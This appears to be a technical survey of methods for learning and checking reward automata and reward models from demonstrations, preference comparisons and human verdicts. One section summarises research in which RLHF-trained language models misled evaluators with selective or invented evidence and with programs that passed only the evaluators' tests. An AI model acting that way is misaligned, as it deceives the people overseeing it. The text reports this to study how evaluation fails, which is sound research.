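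In three office tasks, Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a hand-written automaton when the noisy sensors' detections were 90% reliable. At 80%, it fell behind on the hardest task, which involves visiting four places in order. An older learner that treats every mismatch as a counterexample did well in the office tasks without noise but much worse with it. At 80% reliability, Prob-IRM's performance began to decline when tasks had four places to visit and dropped sharply with five, because each additional place makes an episode without sensor errors rarer.

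The method assumes that the agent knows for certain how each episode ended, for instance because a human supervisor can judge this accurately. Occasional misjudgements might have little effect on the decision to relearn. If the supervisor is wrong in 2% of episodes, and a correct hypothesis gives each false verdict a probability of 1%, the false verdicts add only about 0.09 to the average error. In AFRAI-RL, however, even one false verdict would count as a counterexample and enter the table.

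## Policy success as the test: learning tasks from a demonstrator

AFRAI-RL treats every wrong reward prediction as a counterexample and never accepts a hypothesis. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a more lenient learner, ATIG-DIRL, which stops once its agent completes the task often enough. Its teacher is a demonstrator who can attempt the task but doesn't have to score anything. In the experiments, a program played the demonstrator, and the simulated environment contained the true task.

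### One round of learning

The labels in ATIG-DIRL are subgoals, such as reaching a region called R2. The reward automaton gives a sequence of subgoals a score of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. Each round has four steps:

1. L* makes membership queries. The demonstrator tries to carry out each sequence in the environment, sees whether this completes the task, and answers yes or no.
2. L* builds a hypothesis from the answers.
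3. The learner applies inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. Here the reward comes from a neural network, which assigns a number to each combination of environment state and hypothesis state.
4. The learner computes a policy for this reward and runs it. The share of runs that complete the task is the policy's success ratio.

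If the success ratio exceeds a threshold, the learner stops. Otherwise it uses simulation to look for a sequence on which the hypothesis and the task disagree, passes this counterexample to L* and starts another round.

Memarian and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, and it recovered the exact automaton for each in at most three rounds. The third task is to visit R0, R1, R2 and R3 in that order and then return to R0. In ten environments new to the learner, its success ratio on this task was 0.96. A baseline with a fixed amount of memory scored 0.11, and one without memory scored 0.003. The low score is expected for an agent without memory, because it can't distinguish its first visit to R0 from its last.

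### Why the threshold leaves room for errors

Even with the correct automaton, about 4% of the runs in the new environments failed. If the learner had tested its hypothesis in those environments with a success threshold of 0.97, it would have rejected a correct hypothesis and searched for a counterexample that doesn't exist. A badly fitted reward network or too few demonstrations can also cause the test to fail.

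The threshold therefore has to allow for some ordinary failures, but a wrong automaton can use up the same allowance. Let θ be the threshold, f the share of runs that fail for ordinary reasons, and q the share that fail because of an error in the automaton. The policy's true success ratio exceeds the threshold if

f + q < 1 − θ

With θ = 0.9 and f = 0.04, an automaton error can make almost 6% of the runs fail while the policy still passes the test.

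Chance also affects the result if the learner uses few runs. To exceed a success rate of 0.9 in 20 runs, a policy has to succeed at least 19 times. A policy with a true success rate of 80% passes this test about 7% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% fails it about 26% of the time.

### A wrong automaton for the third task

On the way to the exact automaton for the third task, the learner formed a hypothesis that correctly accepts R0 R1 R2 R3 R0. It also accepts

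R0 R2 R0 R1 R2 R3 R0,

which fails in the environment. According to the hypothesis, an agent that enters R2 too early can make up for it by returning to R0 and going through the correct order. In fact the early visit has already ruined the task. The second-cup hypothesis in the coffee example forgives a trampled plant in the same way.

A policy trained on this hypothesis can easily pass the success test. Suppose that each region is a single cell, the agent never slips, and it takes the quickest route that the hypothesis accepts. It will then never choose the sequence with the early visit to R2, because after that visit it returns to its starting cell in R0 and still has to go to R1, R2, R3 and R0. The hypothesis also accepts the shorter trip that skips the early visit. The error therefore never affects the quickest route, and the success ratio can be 100%.

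Slips make the error matter. Suppose the way from R0 to R1 passes several cells next to R2, and at each of them the agent has a 5% chance of slipping into R2. If nothing else goes wrong, the success ratio depends on the number of these cells:

| Cells next to R2 | True success ratio | Above a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | yes |
| 2 | 90.3% | yes |
| 4 | 81.5% | no |
| 8 | 66.3% | no |

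The agent has little reason to avoid these cells, because the hypothesis treats a slip as a delay. If each return to R0 costs ten steps, slips on the route with four risky cells add an average of 2.3 steps. An agent minimizing steps would therefore choose that route over a safe detour of four steps. Under the true automaton, the detour would prevent a failure in almost one run in five.

The demonstrations can also hide an error. Suppose the plant stands between the start and the coffee machine, and the demonstrator always walks around it. The second-cup hypothesis has no penalty for stepping on the plant at this stage. But a reward network fitted to the demonstrations may still learn to favour walking around it, so the agent delivers the coffee and passes the test even though the automaton still contains the error.

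### When the environment or the policy changes

The hypothesis for the third task passes if the learner tests its policy in a building where the route to R1 stays well away from R2. But a third of the agent's runs fail if it then moves to a building with eight risky cells on the route.

The policy can change as well. Suppose an engineer keeps the second-cup automaton but replaces the reward network with a planner that looks for the quickest route the automaton accepts. The agent then walks over the plant on its way to the coffee and fails every time. Adding a second goal can have a similar effect. If R2 contains a charging station and the agent's battery runs low after its first visit to R0, the intermediate hypothesis for the third task allows it to recharge and start again, although the true task doesn't allow this.

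Other errors, like ignoring a plant behind a locked door, cannot show up until the environment changes. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) give an example from a simulated taxi. The rules "eventually deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent for everything the taxi can do, because every delivery requires an earlier pickup. If the environment changed so that the passenger started on board, the taxi could satisfy the first rule without satisfying the second.

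Even a correct automaton doesn't guarantee that the reward network will work in other environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator's behaviour, a reward learned in one environment may have different optimal policies from the true reward in an environment where actions have different effects. A similar result applies if the agent discounts future rewards at a different rate from the demonstrator, even when the two rates are almost the same.

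Demonstrations in more than one environment can help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations where these would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. However, their rewards have no memory, and the method assumes the expert acts according to a known formula.

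The same idea would make the success test stricter. A learner could run its policy in several buildings, including some where the quickest route passes close to R2. But it would have to choose the buildings without knowing which error it is looking for, and its hypothesis gives it no reason to suspect R2.

### What the environment contributes

In ATIG-DIRL, the demonstrator supplies effort and skill, but the environment determines whether a sequence completes the task, what the success ratio is, and whether a possible counterexample is a real one. The demonstrator could therefore give correct answers without knowing the rule about R2.

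This information is hard to recover from demonstrations alone. In one of Shehab and colleagues' examples, a robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without going through arrangement d. Success earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, while going through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases the robot's later actions don't affect its reward, so the expert acts at random and its behaviour looks the same after success as after failure.

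The true automaton has four states. When the learner was allowed four states, it found more than 1,000 automata (not counting their rewards) that fitted the expert's behaviour, and even a three-state automaton fitted it. The learner had the expert's exact action probabilities for label sequences of up to eight steps, so a shortage of data was not the main problem. A single report from the environment that "a, then d, then b" does not complete the task would have ruled out every automaton that treats that sequence as a success.

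### When only the person knows

A coffee machine can detect that someone has taken a cup, but no sensor in the office can detect that the owner cares about the plant. In such a task, the person has to make every decision that would otherwise be left to the environment.

The membership queries change least. Instead of carrying out each sequence, the person decides whether it would count as a success. The answer's accuracy then depends on the person's judgement at that moment, whereas in ATIG-DIRL even a demonstrator who had forgotten about the plant would see the attempt fail.

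To measure the success ratio, the person must judge every run. To show with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds more than 90% of the time, they would have to watch at least 29 runs, all of them successful (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At ten seconds per run, this takes about five minutes for each hypothesis.

The search for a counterexample is harder to replace. A simulator can generate thousands of sequences, but someone must supply the correct scores before it can identify the ones the hypothesis scores wrongly. Roy and Huang's experiments suggest that checking random rollouts would waste most of the person's time. A program acted as the teacher for rules in four simulated environments (an office, a taxi and two small mazes with locked doors). When they checked 135 wrong hypotheses, 60 random rollouts exposed only three, and 300 exposed 21. The undetected hypotheses were wrong on at most about 0.2%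 of random rollouts.

### Stopping without a verdict

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a way to stop when nobody reports success. The robot keeps a large sample of reward functions that could explain the demonstrations so far. For each of them it calculates how much its current policy would lose:

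(V* − V_robot) / (V* − V_random)

Here V* is the value of the best policy under that reward function, V_robot the value of the robot's policy, and V_random the value of acting at random. A result of 0 means no regret, and 1 means the policy is no better than random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it estimates a 95% probability that the loss is below a chosen limit, with an extra margin because the sample is finite.

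Eleven people tried this in a gridworld and a driving simulation, with the limit set at 0.3. The robot stopped after they had demonstrated what to do in 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving simulation. Two simpler rules were to stop when the policy no longer changed, or when it matched demonstrations that the robot had set aside. These required demonstrations in between 45% and 69% of the states. The participants' demonstrations fell short of the best action 14% of the time in the gridworld and 8% of the time in the driving simulation.

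The robots in this study considered only rewards that depend on the current state, so they could not have represented the third navigation task. In principle, the same calculation works for a sample of automata. Suppose the demonstrations fit two automata, one in which the robot can still succeed after visiting R2 early and one in which it can't, and the robot's route has four risky cells. Under the stricter automaton, the robot would succeed almost 19% less often than a policy that takes the safe detour. With a limit of 0.1, it would keep asking for demonstrations until the stricter automaton's probability fell below about 5% or its own route became safer. A success test in a building without risky cells would not reveal this problem. But if no automaton in the sample includes the rule about R2, the robot will be wrongly confident in its policy.

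### Asking about the sequence that matters

Roy and Huang's learner replaces the search for a counterexample with a comparison between hypotheses. It lists all the temporal-logic rules up to a certain size that fit the answers so far and picks one as its hypothesis. Then it takes another rule from the list and looks for a sequence that the environment allows and that the two rules classify differently. The teacher labels this sequence as acceptable or not, and either answer eliminates one of the two rules. If no such sequence exists, the learner drops the second rule without asking the teacher.

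For the third navigation task, comparison with an automaton that doesn't let the agent recover from an early visit to R2 could lead directly to the sequence R0 R2 R0 R1 R2 R3 R0, however rarely the agent's policy would produce it.

When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a rule equivalent to the true one in all 80 runs across the four environments, and it needed 12.5 labelled sequences on average. The 135 wrong hypotheses came from a quicker version, which stopped when comparisons with only three rivals produced no new question. Often all three rivals were equivalent to the current hypothesis.

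The full comparison guarantees success only if the true rule is on the list. In the experiments, the learner was given the size of the rule to within one symbol, and the simulated teacher never made a mistake. If a person mislabels a sequence, the learner can permanently discard the correct rule. The list also grows quickly, to as many as 5.1 million candidates for rules with seven symbols.

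## From a compared pair of rollouts to a counterexample

Roy and Huang's teacher has to decide whether a single sequence is acceptable, and ATIG-DIRL needs a verdict of success or failure on every run. A person who finds such verdicts hard may still be able to tell which of two runs is better. A learner can check its hypothesis with comparisons alone:

1. It trains a policy on the hypothesis and records a rollout.
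2. It picks a second trajectory from the same environment.
3. It works out from the hypothesis whether the rollout should be better, worse or equally good.
4. It shows the person both and asks a preference query.

If the answer differs from the prediction, the pair is a counterexample. No published study of reward automata appears to have tested this procedure, so support for it comes from the theorems behind REMAP, the comparison-based learner.

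### What a disagreement proves

Suppose an agent trained on the lax hypothesis walks over the plant on its way to the office, while the second trajectory goes around the plant. The hypothesis gives both cpo and co a score of 1 and therefore predicts a tie. The person prefers co, so at least one of the scores is wrong.

If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the answer also shows which rollout the hypothesis scores wrongly, because co must score 1 and cpo 0. If a delivery can also be worth 2, the answer no longer shows this, because the true scores of co and cpo could be 1 and 0, 2 and 1, or 2 and 0. The hypothesis overvalues cpo in the first case, undervalues co in the second and does both in the third.

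Some disagreements are ambiguous even with two scores:

| Hypothesis predicts | Person answers | Conclusion if scores are 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| tie | A is better | A scores 1 and B scores 0 |
| A is better | tie | exactly one of the two scores is wrong |
| A is better | B is better | both scores are wrong |
| A is better | A is better | both scores are right |
| tie | tie | both scores are right, or both are wrong |

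The last row is a problem if both trajectories come from the same policy. In the small grid, the plant stands on the direct route, so every delivery under the lax hypothesis goes over it. The hypothesis then predicts a tie between any two of the agent's rollouts, and the person judges them equal too. More generally, suppose the hypothesis predicts a score of 1 for every rollout and is wrong about a share e of them. Comparing two independent rollouts exposes the error only if exactly one of them is overvalued, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Comparing one rollout with a known success exposes it with probability e.

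| Overvalued rollouts | Two rollouts compared with each other | One rollout compared with a known success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Comparing rollouts with each other finds rare errors almost twice as fast, but it can't find an error that affects every rollout.

The person must also be allowed to answer "equal". If they have to choose between two clean deliveries, either choice contradicts a correct hypothesis.

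### From the pair to a larger automaton

A learner like REMAP can add both sequences and all their prefixes to its table, then fill the new cells with further preference queries. Hsiung and colleagues prove that every hypothesis built from a closed and consistent table satisfies all the comparisons stored so far. They also prove that any other automaton that satisfies these comparisons has more states, unless it differs from the hypothesis only in its scores.

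Every later hypothesis therefore orders the pair as the person did. The next hypothesis must also have at least one more state. REMAP sorts all the sequences in its table, so the old table had already fixed the order of the old hypothesis's states, and assigning them different numbers could not have corrected the prediction. So if the true automaton has n states, the learner needs at most n − 1 counterexample pairs. These two conclusions extend published theorems that Hsiung and colleagues prove for counterexamples that come with their true score.

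In the second-cup hypothesis, for example, a new cup makes up for a trampled plant. Suppose the plant stands between the start and the coffee machine. The agent walks over it and produces pco, while the second trajectory goes around it and produces co. The two tie under the hypothesis, but the person prefers co. The table already contains co, so the learner adds pco and its prefixes and arrives at the true automaton, as in the coffee run. This requires the person to compare each of about 40 new sequences with co once, which takes about seven minutes at ten seconds per answer.

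The lax hypothesis causes a different difficulty. In the coffee run, the table could have produced this hypothesis only if the person had earlier ranked cpo and co as equal. The new preference contradicts those earlier answers, so no assignment of scores satisfies all the constraints, and adding prefixes doesn't help. The learner has to find and ignore the conflicting answers, as Shah and colleagues' learner can, or ask the person about them again. JIRP can reach the lax hypothesis without any wrong answers, so it would only have to add the pair to its data and search again.

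### Order without size

Comparisons of final scores determine the automaton's states, its transitions and the order of its scores, but not always their numerical values. In the coffee task, a learner given the possible scores, 0 and 1, can assign them from the order. This works for any known list of scores, provided that every score on the list occurs in the table.

Otherwise several assignments fit, so comparisons between single cups can't determine whether the agent should try the unreliable machine for strong coffee, however many rollouts the person watches.

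### Comparing totals

A person who watches an agent deliver coffee all morning may judge the whole morning instead of the last step. *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) presents Quintic, which learns from comparisons between whole sequences. The value of a sequence can be the sum, discounted sum or product of the numbers attached to its states, but which of these the teacher uses must be specified in advance.

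Comparing total rewards can reveal the relative sizes of individual rewards. If the person finds one strong coffee as good as two weak ones, strong coffee is worth twice as much as weak. A strong-coffee machine that works four times in ten is then worth less per attempt than a guaranteed weak coffee. Comparisons of totals leave only the unit of reward undetermined, and multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes neither the comparisons nor the best policy.

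But different automata can give a rollout the same total. Suppose every delivery earns 1 and trampling a plant costs 1, while the hypothesis rewards only the first delivery and ignores the plant. A rollout with two deliveries and one trampled plant totals 1 under both. If the person compares it with a rollout that has one delivery and no trampled plants, the hypothesis correctly predicts a tie, although it is wrong about the plant and the second delivery.

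The same difficulty affects the table, because the learner has to know whether two steps earn the same reward before it can treat two prefixes as one state. Quintic tries to infer this from comparisons. Suppose sequence A becomes A⁺ after one more step, and B becomes B⁺. For undiscounted sums, the learner can use two kinds of evidence:

- It compares A with B, and A⁺ with B⁺. If A⁺ is better than B⁺ but A was no better than B, the last step of A⁺ earned more.
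- It compares A⁺ with A, and B⁺ with B. If one step raised its total and the other did not, the first step earned more.

Sometimes neither comparison helps. If A's total rises from 3 to 5 and B's from 1 to 2, their last steps earned 2 and 1. If A's total rises from 3 to 4 and B's from 1 to 3, their last steps earned 1 and 2. All four comparisons have the same answers in both cases. With discounting, the first kind of evidence is available only when A and B have the same length.

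When Quintic cannot infer the answer, it guesses. It prioritizes guesses that make as many rewards as possible equal, because these tend to produce smaller automata, and it backtracks if a guess fails. It also limits how many guesses it can make in a row and raises the limit step by step. Hsiung and colleagues prove that this search eventually finds the smallest correct automaton.

Quintic learned all 25 target automata in experiments where the teacher was a program that answered the comparisons and checked every hypothesis exactly. On average, it needed at least as many preference queries as REMAP, which compares only final scores. In some versions, the program reported only that the hypothesis's total for a counterexample was wrong, without giving the true total. This often increased computing time but did not consistently lead to more hypotheses. The result is encouraging for teachers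 who can't put a number on a rollout, but they would still need a numerical scale to say "it isn't worth 6", which they don't need to state a preference.

### Preferences about something else

Suppose the learner assumes that only the final score matters, but the person also cares about speed. The true coffee automaton gives a quick delivery and a slow one the same score, but the person prefers the quick one. The learner then tries to build an automaton that scores them differently, even though the task rewards them equally.

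Shah and colleagues avoid this with looser preferences, which may rank one success above another, though two sequences that tie must still both be successes or both be failures. A preference for co over cpo then no longer refutes the lax hypothesis, because both could be successes of different quality. A comparison with a known failure, such as standing still, may be more useful. If the person finds cpo no better than that, cpo must also be a failure, and the hypothesis misclassifies it as a success.

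Shah and colleagues also state when one comparison is sure to separate two candidate automata. The two automata must accept different sequences from the pair, each rejecting the one the other accepts, and the teacher must not call the sequences incomparable. No such pair exists for the lax hypothesis and the true automaton, since the lax hypothesis accepts every sequence that the true automaton accepts. A hypothesis that ignores the plant and forbids early office visits is easier to refute, because it accepts cpo and rejects oco, while the true automaton does the opposite.

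### Choosing the second trajectory

When scores are 0 or 1, comparing an overvalued rollout with any trajectory that the hypothesis scores correctly will expose the error. If the second trajectory is a success, the person prefers it, but the hypothesis predicts a tie. If it is a failure, the person sees a tie, but the hypothesis predicts that the rollout is better. The choice of second trajectory matters more for errors that the rollout doesn't contain, such as undervalued sequences, which a trained policy rarely produces.

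**An earlier policy's rollout** takes no extra work to produce and can show that the learner has lost something it once had right. Suppose an earlier policy fetched coffee by way of the office. The strict hypothesis scores this trajectory 0 and predicts that the current policy's delivery is better, but the person considers the two equal. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that both policies make, such as walking over the plant.

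**A random variation** of the rollout can reveal errors close to the agent's usual route. If the plant is beside that route, a changed action may move the agent onto the plant. The lax hypothesis still predicts a tie between the two rollouts, but the person prefers the original. Random changes are much less likely to produce oco in the small grid.

**A demonstration** shows where the person's own idea of good behaviour leads. If the person goes through the office to fetch coffee, the strict hypothesis wrongly predicts that the demonstration fails. Demonstrations also provide an estimate of regret without any numerical rewards. With scores of 0 or 1, the agent's average shortfall is

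P(person prefers the demonstration) − P(person prefers the rollout)

Pairs in which the demonstration and the rollout both succeed or both fail cancel out. If the person prefers the demonstration in 15 of 100 pairs and the rollout in three, the agent succeeds about 12 percentage points less often than the demonstrator. This difference equals the regret only if the demonstrator behaves optimally. The comparisons also don't test sequences that neither the agent nor the demonstrator produces, such as those involving a plant in a far corner.

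Hsiung and colleagues suggest in their work on REMAP that a collection of recordings could supply the preferences. In their example, a program takes dashcam footage of drivers avoiding debris and ranks each manoeuvre by how often drivers choose it. In the coffee task, such a ranking could support the strict hypothesis, since an early visit to the office may be harmless but rare.

**A rival hypothesis** that fits all the answers so far can supply a rollout that is best under its own rules. Suppose again that the agent takes a 40-step route under the strict hypothesis, although a delivery through the office takes six steps. A policy trained on a rival that permits early office visits takes the short route. Under the strict hypothesis this delivery fails, but the person sees both deliveries succeed.

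If both automata lead to the same route, the two trajectories are identical and comparing them is useless. Roy and Huang's direct search would still find a sequence, such as oco, on which the automata disagree. But if the rival is the true automaton, the strict hypothesis does no harm in that environment, because the agent already behaves optimally.

The learner also has to choose which rivals to compare with its hypothesis, and the most similar one is often a poor choice. In Roy and Huang's experiments with a simulated teacher, a quick version of the learner compared its hypothesis with three rivals at a time. When it could ask about any sequence and started with the rivals that behaved most like the hypothesis, it found the right rule in 64 of 100 runs. Many of those rivals were the same rule as the hypothesis, written differently. The learner succeeded in all 100 runs when it started with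 the least similar rivals, and also when it started with rivals whose distinguishing sequence split the remaining candidates most evenly. In the four simulated environments, it succeeded in 64 of 80 runs with the even-split order and in 40 or 41 with the other orders.

After a disagreement, the learner could also ask the person for a reason. Roy and Huang's learner can ask general questions such as "Is something required missing?" In the simulated environments, searching first among rules that matched a correct answer reduced the average number of labelled sequences from 12.5 to 10.5. Using wrong answers in this way reduced success from 80 of 80 runs to 43, even when the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival left in its search. When the answers only determined which rivals came first, the learner that made all these comparisons still succeeded in every run.

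### Searching for a preferred deviation

A learner can search for a second trajectory that the teacher would prefer, rather than take one from a ready source. Fishell and colleagues' PALS does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible continuations and concentrates on the most promising ones. Its audit looks for deviations that a preference oracle (the source of the answers) ranks above the current hypothesis. Because the audit judges deviations by the oracle's preference rather than by their score under the hypothesis, it can find a route that the hypothesis undervalues.

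In PALS, the hypothesis is a policy for a game, so a preferred deviation proves that better play exists. Unlike in the coffee examples, it doesn't identify a wrong score in a reward automaton.

PALS also lets the oracle change during learning. The user supplies safety rules in temporal logic, and a component called a shield corrects the oracle whenever the hypothesis breaks a rule. In the coffee task, a rule against trampling the plant before delivery could compensate if a person forgets the plant when comparing sequences. The person would have to accept that the rule overrides some of their earlier answers.

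Fishell and colleagues demonstrate PALS on Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a driver picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. They also compare it with Q-learning and tree search on a set of game benchmarks, and sketch a proof that PALS finds optimal policies under modest assumptions about the game's structure.

A human oracle would limit how far such an audit can search. At ten seconds per comparison, 1,000 comparisons take almost three hours. A program could select a few deviations for the person to judge, but it would first have to rank them. Ranking them by the current hypothesis would discard the undervalued routes before the person saw them. Ranking them by how much the rival hypotheses' values for them differ would keep those routes in the search, as long as at least one rival assigns them the correct value.

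## People judging the behaviour of policies trained on learned rewards

Researchers have often asked people to judge the behaviour of trained agents, but the learned reward in that work is usually a neural network or a weighted sum of features. In many of the experiments, a program again replaces the person. Some of the results also apply to reward automata, while others depend on the simpler form of the reward.

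### Clips from the current policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on Atari games and simulated robotics tasks without giving them the score. Contractors read a short description of the task and compared pairs of one- to two-second clips. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. A neural network was trained on their answers to predict reward, the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors then compared new clips of the agent. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

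To test whether the new clips mattered, the team also trained agents using only queries from the start of training. In this comparison, a program that knew the true score answered the queries. These agents did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The early clips showed only what the agent did at that stage, so the network had learned only part of the true reward.

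A clip in which the agent wins a point would reveal the error. Comparing two of these endless volleys would not, just as comparing two deliveries over the plant doesn't refute the lax hypothesis.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several papers on language models which also suggest that comparing the current model's outputs often gives better results than using a fixed collection of comparisons, though it argues that methods for fixed collections still deserve study. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a guarantee for one such method, assuming that people's choices follow a known formula. The method is pessimistic, meaning that it values a policy cautiously where the data leave the reward uncertain. In the coffee task, a pessimistic agent would walk around the plant as long as some automaton that fits the data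 penalises stepping on it. It would also keep avoiding early office visits as long as the strict hypothesis fits the data, so caution protects against overvalued sequences but not undervalued ones.

Short clips don't suit reward automata. A two-second clip of the agent entering the office with coffee doesn't show whether it trampled the plant earlier. The judge would have to watch each episode from the start, and Christiano and colleagues found that the time people took to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length for all but the shortest clips.

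Neural networks also tolerate inconsistent answers better than L* and REMAP, which treat every answer as true. The 2017 experiments trained the network on the assumption that one answer in ten is random. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards. A network can average out such differences, but a single false difference in the table of L* or REMAP can split one state into two.

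Predicting people's choices well doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares several ways of learning a reward on 12 simulated tasks. The methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well. Similarly, an automaton's error rate on random sequences predicts its regret poorly.

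### Behaviour that only looks right

Fresh clips help only if the judge can see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its gripper in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

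Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect with paid evaluators. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, the training reward came from two networks that imitate human judgements, one specific to the task and one general. For the programs, it came from the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

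| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct than before training. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. The evaluators also became more confident when they mistakenly approved wrong outputs.

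Such mistakes weaken any check based on a number of approved rollouts. Suppose a policy fails in a share q of its rollouts and the judge approves a failed rollout with probability f. The judge then rejects at least q(1 − f) of all rollouts. If 60 independent rollouts all win approval, this gives 95% confidence that

q ≤ 5% / (1 − f)

With a perfect judge, the limit is 5%. At the rates for task-specific questions, it is 8.5% before training and 14% after. If the gripper blocks the camera's view every time, f is 1, and approvals provide no information about q, however many there are.

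An agent trained on a fixed reward automaton gains nothing from looking good to a person, because only the labels affect its score. Appearances become a danger again when the learner revises the automaton to fit a person's verdicts. Suppose one plant is hidden from the camera behind a desk, and the person approves deliveries in which the agent tramples it. If the labels don't record which plant the agent stepped on, the label sequence cpo scores 1 in some episodes and 0 in others, and no automaton fits both. If the labels do record it, the learner can build an automaton that punishes only visible trampling, and the agent has no reason to spare the hidden plant. Showing the judge the labels next to the video would reveal every p, provided that the detector is reliable.

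### Showing the judge extreme cases

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let the learner construct trajectories for the judge instead of waiting for the agent to produce them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- **High predicted reward**, to find behaviour that the reward model overvalues.
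- **Low predicted reward**, to check what the model considers unsafe and to collect more examples of it.
- **High uncertainty**, where several networks trained on the same answers disagree most.
- **Novelty**, which means trajectories unlike any that the judge has already labelled.

The judge labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In all the experiments, the judge was a program that knew the true reward.

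A navigation task in which the agent had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap shows what each kind of query can reveal. The agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training, but next to the trap in the final test. The first demonstrations contained neutral steps followed by good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. Trained on these, the reward model wrongly assigned high reward to going even further in that direction. The first high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner, beyond the goal, and the judge corrected the error by labelling them "neutral". Later, the low-reward queries were concentrated in the trap, and the uncertain ones along the edges of the goal and the trap. The novel queries were in the corners of the map and confirmed that neither region extended that far.

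ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. A learner that asked only about its current policy's rollouts identified none of them, and its agent failed 75% of the time. But the test moved the agent's starting point to produce this difference. When the agent started where it had trained, ReQueST did no better than the learner that used rollouts. Constructed trajectories can find errors that rollouts in the current environment miss because they matter only after a change, such as unlocking a door to a plant.

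Reddy and colleagues also removed each kind of query in turn. In the navigation task, only removing the uncertain queries made results worse. In a car-racing game, removing the low-reward queries did the most harm, because the car rarely left the road unless the learner looked for such cases. The racing queries worked best when the trajectories were physically possible, since impossible ones were hard to interpret, but the navigation queries could move the agent anywhere on the map in a single step.

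In the coffee task, querying high-scoring sequences finds overvalued ones efficiently, but querying low-scoring sequences is a poor way to find undervalued ones. The table counts the errors among the 64 three-label sequences.

| Hypothesis | Errors among all sequences | Among those it scores 1 | Among those it scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 2 of 64 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 54 |
| Second cup | 1 of 64 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 55 |
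| Strict | 1 of 64 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 57 |

The strict hypothesis makes one error, oco, which gets a low score along with 56 genuine failures, so searching the low-scoring sequences is hardly better than drawing sequences at random. Querying sequences on which rival hypotheses disagree, the automaton equivalent of uncertain queries, would find oco more efficiently.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with human judges. The agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors first explored the arena for 160 hours to provide data for the learner's model. A contractor then spent eight hours drawing curves for 500 short clips of random behaviour to show how good each moment was. Another 200 clips, half with high and half with low predicted reward, took two hours. The method led to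 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard training, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average.

The procedure as described ends when "a human deems the reward model to be good enough", which is very close to answering "yes" to an equivalence query. But the team used exactly two rounds of feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well people make that decision.

Rahtz and colleagues give a good example of an overvalued behaviour. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the best policy for the learned reward would have been to walk up to an apple and stay there. They added a handwritten bonus for moments when the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, as it does when the agent eats the apple. The bonus depends on what happened a few steps earlier, so it supplies a little of the memory that a reward automaton has.

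### A short exam for a linear reward

Under strong assumptions, a few questions can prove that a reward leads to the right behaviour. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, describe an exam in which a person sets the questions and a robot answers them. They assume that the robot always acts optimally for its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the person also uses:

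R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features of a position s, such as whether it is water, and w holds their weights. Suppose action a is best for the person in position s and action b is not. Let Φ(s, a) be the total of the features, discounted over time, that follow if the robot takes a and then acts as the person would want. A robot with weights w′ passes this question if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

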